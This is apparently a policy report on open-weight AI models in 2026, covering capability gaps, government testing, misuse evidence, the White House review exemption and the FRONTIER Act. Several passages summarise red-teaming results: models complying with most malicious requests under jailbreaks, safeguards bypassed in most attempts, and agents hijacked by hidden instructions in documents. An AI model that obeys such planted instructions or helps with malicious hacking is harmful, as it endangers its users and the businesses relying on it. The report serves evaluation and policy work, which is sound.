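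The true gap may be longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent on a public set of programming problems, but they scored 42 and 61 percent on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. The private test may be better at separating strong models, but either way the public scores understate the gap between the two.

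A single score reported by a developer is even less reliable. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI had already concluded in June that CyberGym scores were close to their practical maximum and that some task descriptions were too vague. A small lead on the test is therefore weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

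These estimates suggest that NTIA's "policymaking runway", the advance notice policymakers get from closed models of what open-weight models will soon be able to do, is now between two and seven months. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. By October, GLM-5.3 was 2 points below GPT-5.5 and 5 below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index.

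But a gap in months compares only what models can do, so it does not measure marginal risk. An attacker also cares whether a model will refuse a request and whether anyone is monitoring its use. CAISI switched off the filters and monitoring around the American models for its capability tests. An open-weight model that only matches a closed model from February may therefore still give an attacker something new, unless an earlier open-weight model was nearly as good.

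### Do safeguards last?

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk more directly before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed that someone would modify the models for harmful purposes. They therefore trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as they could make them in biology and hacking, and compared the results with what was already available.

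The modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. It might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but not substantially. OpenAI cited these findings in its decision to release the weights.

The design is sensible because it tests the model an attacker could build rather than the version the developer releases. It also uses other open-weight models as a baseline, the comparison NTIA thought most relevant. The comparison with o3 is less convincing because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and ban them. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, and although its researchers had all the resources they needed to find a dangerous result, the company wanted to release the model.

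The study describes one model in mid-2025, when the best open-weight models were much weaker. A worst-case estimate can also go out of date after the release, as people find better ways to improve the model. The result is therefore little evidence about GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is a reason to repeat the test for each major release.

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data. They trained several models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data and compared them with one trained on unfiltered data.

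The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did about as well on unrelated tests. Their protection also withstood more than ten times as much later training on dangerous material as earlier kinds did. This is probably the most encouraging result on open-weight safety so far, because the protection stays in the weights and does not depend on the user's cooperation.

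However, models of that size are tiny next to Ergo or Kimi, and nobody has publicly shown that filtering works as well at the frontier. Filtering also restricts what a model knows, but not how well it reasons. It is particularly difficult to use against hacking, because a model learns to attack software from much the same material it needs to learn to write and repair software, and removing all of that material would make it a poor programming assistant.

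Filters also make mistakes, and a model can learn from whatever they miss. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model during training so that the developer could delete that part before release. This method handled imperfect labels better than filtering did, but they tested it on small models. In July 2026, AISI judged that no current approach guarantees safety, although combining several could reduce the risk meaningfully.

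The leading open-weight models of 2026 seem to have had weaker protection than this research suggests is possible. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. In tests by the research group SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

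CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It only varied the wording of requests and did not test copies modified to remove refusals. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, while a low rate is more informative because it means even an unskilled user would meet little resistance.

Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3, postponing the release of the weights by two weeks for further safety work and giving selected security partners access first, much as American companies have done with closed models. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights.

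In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the released model and got past its safeguards in most attempts. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that closed models are safer. Still, the finding is in line with what CAISI and SaferAI saw in the previous version.

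### What government testers found

CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models. The first major one, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of an AI agent. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models.

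Unlike the other risks tested, hijacking mainly endangers the business that uses the model, so it is a reason to tell customers about a model's weaknesses but not to keep the weights private.

The 2026 report on GLM-5.2 gives more detail about the tasks:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build the most powerful exploit possible from each of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
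| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult security puzzles from a set of 285 | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |

These scores contradict some of Z.ai's publicity, which placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming. On CAISI's private programming test, it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. This alone makes outside testing valuable, since customers and officials would otherwise have had to rely on the developer's claims.

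CAISI and AISI then assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, which the testers did not name. The comparison is hard to use without the names, because readers cannot tell whether the American models were available to the public or only to selected partners.

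The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, and Moonshot had announced it would release the weights at the end of that month. Governments can therefore test an open-weight model and warn people about it before the weights are released, at least if the developer offers it as a service first. By contrast, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out three weeks after that model's weights were released.

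CAISI's safeguard tests on GLM-5.2 do not show whether the difference between the American and Chinese models comes from Chinese training or from open weights. All the American models were closed and had their usual filters switched on, while CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any protection that their developers' services might add. This fairly represents what an attacker could do with a downloaded model. Testing an American open-weight model such as Ergo would help to separate the effect of Chinese training from that of open weights.

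Some of the evidence is also thin. The test of malicious hacking requests had only 30 questions, and one of DeepSeek's hacking scores was a statistical estimate from part of the test. Outsiders cannot check the private tests, although keeping them private prevents developers from training on the answers. CAISI does publish its settings and margins of error, and it reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

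One political criticism of CAISI is that it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. When CAISI published its DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That does not make the measurements wrong, but CAISI kept publishing detailed reports on Chinese models in July and September 2026, after officials had reportedly told it to pause its public reports on model reviews. The public has therefore learned much more from the government about the weaknesses of Chinese open-weight models than about those of American closed models.

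Even a perfect capability test would measure only part of the marginal risk. It can show that a model builds exploits that the previous open-weight model could not, but not how many people would use that ability or whether they could have bought the same help elsewhere.

### Evidence of misuse

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to AI services. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were of familiar types, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

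This is the best evidence so far that criminals use open-weight models in practice. It does not justify attributing the whole increase to these models, because the agency named resold access as an alternative. That suggests the restrictions on closed services are also failing to keep some attackers out. The agency did not say how many attacks involved each, which models the attackers used or how much damage the attacks did.

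The rise began soon after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. The two may be connected, but closed models and the tools for running agents were improving at the same time. To estimate the marginal risk, investigators would need to know what the same attackers would have done without open-weight models. Some would have used stolen accounts or older software, and others might have given up.

Better figures will be hard to get because only the developers of closed models have logs to search for misuse. Published cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if criminals prefer open ones. A shortage of reported cases involving open models is weak evidence that they are rarely misused.

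*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments on the period between when a software maker publishes a security fix and when users receive it. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use Firefox (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

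At that price, a small criminal group could afford an attack that used to require scarce expertise. But the experiment shows only that the attack is possible, and nobody has reported criminals using GLM-5.3 this way. It also suggests that software makers could reduce the risk by getting fixes to users faster, a remedy unrelated to open weights.

### Cost, adoption and research

The benefits are easier to document, though researchers have rarely measured them in the same units as the risks. The clearest benefit is lower cost. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, less than a fortieth as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Low prices help attackers as much as they help a hospital that wants to check its own software.

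Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60 percent as much. Mozilla has long campaigned for open technology, but it took the scores from Artificial Analysis. Some of the report's examples involve people who have no commercial service available, such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. The cassava model is small enough to fit on the phone, so these benefits do not show that the weights of the most powerful models need to be public.

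CAISI reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January of that year. Downloads are a crude measure of adoption, because one person can download a model many times without using it and a company can serve millions of customers from a single download. They also don't measure how much users would lose if they had to pay for a closed model.

Open-weight models also help defenders. Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have advanced tools, not only the organisations a company like Anthropic selects. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, although others dispute how strongly this supports open weights. Nobody has yet measured whether such models prevent more attacks than they assist.

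Open weights also make outside research much easier. AISI uses them for safety research that requires access to a model's internal workings. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it without needing Z.ai's permission or having to let Z.ai edit the report. METR, by contrast, could investigate Anthropic only on the company's terms. Outsiders can also repeat a disputed test of an open-weight model for as long as copies exist.

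## Why the review framework leaves out open-weight models

People briefed on the review framework in August 2026 said that a covered frontier model must be closed and that nothing in the text should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release, according to Axios. The provision on released models reassures people who already use them. The restriction to closed models probably matters more, because it leaves out developers who are about to publish the weights of a powerful model.

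The White House had not commented on the exclusion when Tech Brew published *The White House sets open weights free* that week, and officials do not seem to have explained it publicly since. Most proposed reasons are therefore inferences from officials' general statements about open models and from how the procedure works.

### Have officials extended the framework?

Officials may not have intended the exemption to last. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal that when they presented the framework on 4 August, they told people from the industry that they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report that draws partly on the *Wall Street Journal*, says exempt models might need review if they later made a breakthrough. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report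 that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

There was no public sign by early December that the framework had been amended. The government's index of records in Protect Democracy's lawsuit lists only one version, dated 31 July, although the same search found messages from as late as 17 September. An amended text therefore probably did not exist in mid-September, at least in the files that officials searched. Officials could have changed the framework later, or simply told developers of open-weight models that they were welcome to take part, without outsiders knowing.

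If WIRED's account is right, the disagreement is only about whether to write a rule for strong open models before or after one appears, since hardly anyone wants the government to review weak ones. A rule that officials adopt in response to a dangerous release would come too late to prevent it.

### American policy on open models

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, issued that July, gives several reasons to support open-weight models. Startups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data in-house, and researchers often need the weights for rigorous experiments. According to the plan, open models could also become global standards, so America needs "leading open models founded on American values".

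The plan leaves the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and calls for a supportive environment for open models. To create one, it recommends easier access to computing power, shared research resources and help for small businesses that want to adopt open models. It does not recommend exempting open models from security testing. The plan is good evidence that the administration likes open models, but it does not explain why a voluntary review should leave them out.

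The administration was less united about Chinese open models. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against them. Officials who worried about stifling innovation halted the draft and several other proposals, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). By July 2026, some of those officials had left, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a much lower price. Axios reported that support for a ban was growing again.

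The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising *New York Times* reporting, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then debated for weeks how far to intervene. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against these ideas, and the administration dropped them for the time being in favour of making American models more competitive.

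The companies warned against "premature restrictions on open models" in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July with 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI had also signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before officials presented the framework. Nvidia staff then took part in the meetings on 4 August, where open-source models came up, according to Axios.

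This sequence makes it plausible that the industry's lobbying shaped the exemption, but nobody has reported what Huang asked for. The letter opposes prohibitions but does not object to voluntary testing, and it praises open weights for making "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" possible. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains commercially when more organisations run their own models.

On the day of the meetings, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build U.S. open source" and wanted the whole world to prefer it. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) pointed out that the timing was awkward, because his office had helped exclude the same kind of technology from the security tests.

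Bessent made a similar argument to Congress in September. He said that Chinese firms distil American closed models, training their own models on the outputs, and that more American open-source AI was the key to pushing back, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). His view matters more than most because the Treasury is one of the agencies in charge of the review framework. However, support for open models was not consistent across the government. In August, the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies for national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

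### Competition and the power of closed companies

Tech Brew considered competition with China the most likely reason for the exemption, because a lighter burden might encourage American companies to release more open models. Cairncross and Bessent have both said they want more of these models, but neither has publicly said that the review would hinder their release. Cairncross came closest at Black Hat, where he said that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours. But he was arguing against traditional regulation, and his argument would apply equally to closed models.

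A voluntary review of only the most capable models would burden very few American open-weight developers, and a developer in a hurry could decline. A month's delay still matters, though, when rivals release better models every few months. After the June directive against Anthropic, a developer might also doubt that declining is safe. The competition argument therefore has some merit, but it is a better argument for a shorter review of open models than for no review.

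Federal review also probably has little effect on which models businesses choose. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that companies use Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. DoorDash, for example, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models. An American developer could compete for that work by lowering its prices, whether or not the government had tested its model.

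Kyle Chan of Brookings inferred a different motive. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, he said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, expressed this fear in July, when he called the leading closed labs a duopoly by revenue and accused them of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". However, Sacks was writing about proposals to restrict open models and did not give this fear as the reason for the exemption.

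The fear of concentration is reasonable, because if a few companies control all the most capable models, they can raise prices, and a breach at one of them affects a large share of users. But some developers of open-weight models, including Meta and Amazon, are among the largest companies in the world and hardly need protection from a voluntary test. A rule that exempts less capable models would protect startups and universities just as well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports such a rule.

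The companies' motives deserve some suspicion too. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both planning to sell shares to the public, had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute as a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power. He may be right about the motives, but they are not a basis for deciding which models the government should test.

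### Capability, safeguards and controlled access

Open models do not yet match the best American closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted when they reported the exemption. Officials reportedly might add open models after a breakthrough, which suggests that some of them thought the lag made review unnecessary for now. If so, the exemption is redundant, because the framework already excludes any model without state-of-the-art capabilities. The exemption makes a difference only when an open model is strong enough to qualify, which is when officials would most want to test it.

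A lag is also less reassuring if danger depends on what a model can do rather than how it ranks against other models. The classified threshold in the executive order seems to be a fixed level of cyber ability. If closed models cross it in April, open models six months behind will cross it in October, though they may still trail the best closed models by just as much.

Tech Brew suggested that the framework also leaves out open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards, which makes a government safety review "pretty toothless". This is true of tests of how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests. But testers can also test a model without its safeguards, as CAISI often does and as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

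The framework may also leave out open-weight models because its procedure depends on controlled access. Secure storage, access logs and early access for chosen partners are pointless for a model that anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy described the framework to Axios as "a pre-release cooperation mechanism", which fits this explanation, though no official is known to have given this reason.

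However, the weights of an open model are also secret until the developer publishes them, so the pre-release part of the procedure would work almost unchanged. The government could hold the weights under the same terms for 30 days, and trusted partners could have the model early. Z.ai did something similar when it gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3.

Review before release also matters more for open models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June and restore it with a new filter, but no developer can do that with published weights. Even Nvidia's letter acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". If the government can examine only some models before release, it should prioritize those that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

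Amodei therefore wants compulsory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In his view, whether open models are more dangerous, and whether developers can reduce the danger, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Anthropic sells access to closed models and might benefit from delays to open competitors, but the rule would also apply to its own models.

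Although the review gives officials no power to stop a release, a developer who learns of a serious problem before publishing can fix it or wait, and may face lawsuits for ignoring the warning. Supporters of the exemption can reply that a determined developer will publish anyway, which limits what a review could achieve. The exemption also leaves room for some federal testing, since CAISI could test an American open-weight model under a separate agreement. However, such a model would have no route to the security agencies' classified benchmarks, and its release would not include a planned period of early access for defenders.

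### How much time does a review buy?

Suppose an American developer gives the government a closed model on 1 March and agrees to the full 30 days. Suppose also that trusted partners then have exclusive access for another 30 days, since the executive order does not set the length of this period. An unreviewed open-weight model matches the closed model three to seven months after the closed model's public release, which is roughly the gap that recent tests have found.

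| Date | What happens | Who can use the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Government review begins | The developer and the government |
| 31 March | Review ends | Trusted partners as well |
| 30 April | Public release of the closed model | Anyone, through a service with filters and monitoring |
| 30 July to 30 November | An open-weight model catches up | Anyone, without filters or monitoring |

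The procedure works fairly well if its aim is to give defenders a head start. Trusted partners have one month to find and repair flaws before the public gets the closed model, and four to eight months before attackers can run an equally capable open model without filters. Other organisations can use the closed model for three to seven months before the open one arrives, and they have to install the repairs in that time. Exempting open-weight models does not shorten any of these periods, because defenders have already learned from the closed model what the open one will be able to do.

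However, most of the head start comes from the lag between closed and open-weight models, not from the review. Without the review, partners could have the model on 1 March and the public on 31 March. If open-weight developers catch up partly by learning from the public closed model, for instance by distilling it, they would also finish a month earlier, and the partners' lead would still be four to eight months. If they work to their own schedule, the lead would be five to nine months, so a full review would shorten defenders' lead by a month.

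In return, officials learn which systems are at risk and can help choose partners the developer might have overlooked, such as small utilities. Some developers might also skip the partner period if the framework did not call for one. Anthropic did not need that encouragement, since it had set up Project Glasswing two months before the order.

The problem is much worse in biology, where a lead of eight months would not be enough. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to develop and distribute, even in the best case. The federal benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, and the example is no reason to worry less about other risks.

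Reviewing the closed model does very little to keep a capability from spreading. From 30 July at the earliest, anyone with enough computing power can run an equivalent model without restrictions. The review delays that date only if open-weight developers depend on the closed model's release, and then by a month.

Extending the framework to American open-weight models would not solve this problem by itself. If the December gaps held, at 93 days for the leading Chinese open-weight model and 177 days for the leading American one, the Chinese model in the example would catch up on 1 August and the American one on 24 October. Even if officials persuaded the American company to withhold its weights, the capability would by then have been freely available for 12 weeks. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and hopes that China would cooperate on the risk of biological weapons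 out of self-interest.

Reviewing an American open model would be more useful if the model were ahead of the Chinese ones, or were the first open model with a particular dangerous ability. Review would also help defenders plan. In the example, they know that an unfiltered equivalent is coming but not whether it will arrive in July or November. A developer that showed its model to the government 30 days before publishing the weights would give defenders a date. The American and British assessment of Kimi K3 gave a similar warning in July.

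### Does the exemption help open-weight developers?

Some people told Nolan that the exemption would help companies that release open weights catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would treat federal review as a seal of approval and choose closed models instead. PYMNTS thought the exclusion had begun to matter for banks, payment firms and merchants, which like open models because they can control their own data and costs. A bank's compliance staff might find it easier to defend a model that the government had examined.

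There is little evidence of such an effect so far. No company has publicly confirmed that a model went through the August framework, so customers cannot yet choose models on that basis. The risk will grow if developers start to advertise their reviews, particularly while the framework's text is secret and customers cannot check what a review involved.

The government could remove this disadvantage by letting developers of open-weight models volunteer for review, so that each could choose between the credibility of a review and the speed of skipping it. Officials could probably make this change without a new executive order, because the existing order bases coverage on cyber capability and the reported restriction to closed models comes from the framework.

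### Chinese models as a question of access and procurement

The framework was never going to cover the leading Chinese open models because it relies on developers wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. "China doesn't care about that", a source told Axios. Hoefer described restrictions on Chinese models as a separate dispute about access (whether American companies may use or host the models) and procurement (what the government and its contractors may buy).

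Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warned that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The effect is probably small. Including American open models in the framework would have placed no obligations on Moonshot or Alibaba, and could have slowed their American competitors slightly.

The administration has considered several stronger measures:

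- **The Entity List:** In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to this trade blacklist, which Axios expected would effectively cut off American access without a licence.
- **Conditions on hosting:** A draft executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- **An official warning:** The National Security Agency (NSA) and Cairncross's office considered an advisory on threats from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged companies from using their models.

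Officials halted all of these in 2025, together with the Commerce draft on supply chains, and shelved the sanctions they debated in July 2026. The Entity List is also poorly suited to open weights because it mainly controls what Americans may supply to a listed company, so it would not clearly stop a business from running weights it had already downloaded. The hosting order would have addressed the risk to customers more directly, though a small company could hardly guarantee the security of a model it did not train.

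None of these measures would do much about misuse. Amodei opposes a ban because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so it would take the model away from American startups but not from criminals in other countries. His argument is more convincing because he opposes a ban even though it would help Anthropic commercially. He supports tighter controls on exports of powerful chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Those measures might slow the development of new Chinese models, including ones that their developers never release.

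American businesses that rely on Chinese models face other risks, including the agent hijacking that CAISI found in its DeepSeek tests. Bresnick also warned that Beijing might stop foreign users from getting updates. A downloaded model would keep working, but a company that had built its software around regular improvements would be stuck with an ageing model.

The Republican chairs of two House committees raised these concerns in a report of 20 November 2026, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They said Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted Chinese models, and called the trend a security risk. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

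This is more proportionate than a general ban because it applies where a compromised model could do the most damage and leaves other businesses free to choose. It depends on affordable American alternatives. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for American ones. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many sectors (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

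The House chairmen warned that removing Chinese models would take years once companies depended on them. That is a good reason to settle the procurement rules soon, so contractors know which models they can use before building more software around them.

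## Bills in Congress that would require publication

Members of both parties in Congress have proposed federal laws that would require developers to publish their frameworks. The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. The bill builds on SB 53 and would add outside checks on the largest companies and override state laws on the same subjects. It would not require the government to publish its own review framework.

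### What developers would publish

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses California's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, then sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
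| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | The same, plus a published framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | All of these, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company has to meet both tests to enter a higher tier. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earns anything and so avoid the strictest duties. He thinks meeting either test should be enough. He also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, because better algorithms may produce equally dangerous models with less computation.

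The framework would have to cover nine subjects, nearly the same as the ten in California's SB 53. The main improvement on SB 53 is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. California lets companies decide how precise to be, and many have been vague. The same deadline applies to rules for licensing verifiers and rules defining which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require a new disclosure. Officials would have to propose all three sets of rules publicly and take comments.

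However, the section that penalises developers for inadequate frameworks lists the nine subjects but does not refer to the minimum requirements. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, frameworks must meet those requirements, so the sponsors evidently intend this. A company facing a fine could still dispute that, and adding a sentence to the bill would settle the question.

Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could therefore be fined up to $30 million, whereas California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

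The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But the reports would go confidentially to the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who asked for them. Congress and the president would get an anonymous summary once a year.

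### Two kinds of outside check

Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. As with the Illinois audits, a company could pass easily if the commitments in its framework were weak.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine internal use as well as public releases. It would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether those plans were adequate.

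The standard for "adequate" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This could be quite permissive, because a 1 percent chance of $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of $10 million, and a popular model could easily be worth more than that to its users. Most of the benefit would go to the company and its customers, while the damage might fall on people who never used the model. The bill doesn't limit how much risk benefits can justify, so the strictness of the standard depends largely on the methods the Under Secretary accepts.

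King argues that IVOs would compete for business and value their reputations, and that the government could revoke a bad one's licence. As he notes, no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or expensive, but a developer in a hurry may also prefer one that asks few questions. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry and orders yearly reports to Congress on whether they are. It also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The government would therefore have to rely mainly on the threat of revoking licences to keep IVOs strict.

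Fathom, which promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. As written, the bill lets the Under Secretary order another assessment but does not clearly require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations.

### Redactions

Developers could redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last ground is worryingly broad, because a framework largely describes such mechanisms. A company could cite it to remove the details readers need to judge its safeguards.

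The bill does more than SB 53 to let officials check redactions, because companies would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. For IVO reports, federal and state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The bill does not provide the same review for frameworks or transparency reports. IVO reports and supporting material sent to the Under Secretary would also be exempt from FOIA, so the public would mostly have to rely on the companies' redacted versions.

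### How the bill treats open weights

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. As in California, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, and the bill also lists this as an example of a "substantial modification". Suppose a company offers a model through its own service in March and publishes the weights in June. If the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the company would have to publish a second transparency report. This makes sense because the filters it described in March would not apply to copies of the model run outside its service.

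The definition of a critical safety incident could cause trouble for open-weight developers because it includes any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights, even if it causes no harm. If a licence forbids users to remove a model's safeguards, the developer might have to report every altered copy it learned about. The sponsors probably had theft and tampering in mind, and could make that clear by limiting this part of the definition to weights the developer has not published.

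Critics of restrictions on open weights, such as Nvidia, could accept most of the bill because it mainly requires disclosure. They have more reason to worry about its emergency powers, which could stop a release.

### Emergency orders and the existing federal review

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

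Developers would have better protection than Anthropic had in June, when it got about 90 minutes' notice. Officials would have to explain an order and give the company a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. At a hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, so Anthropic's 19-day suspension could have ended before it got a ruling. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds.

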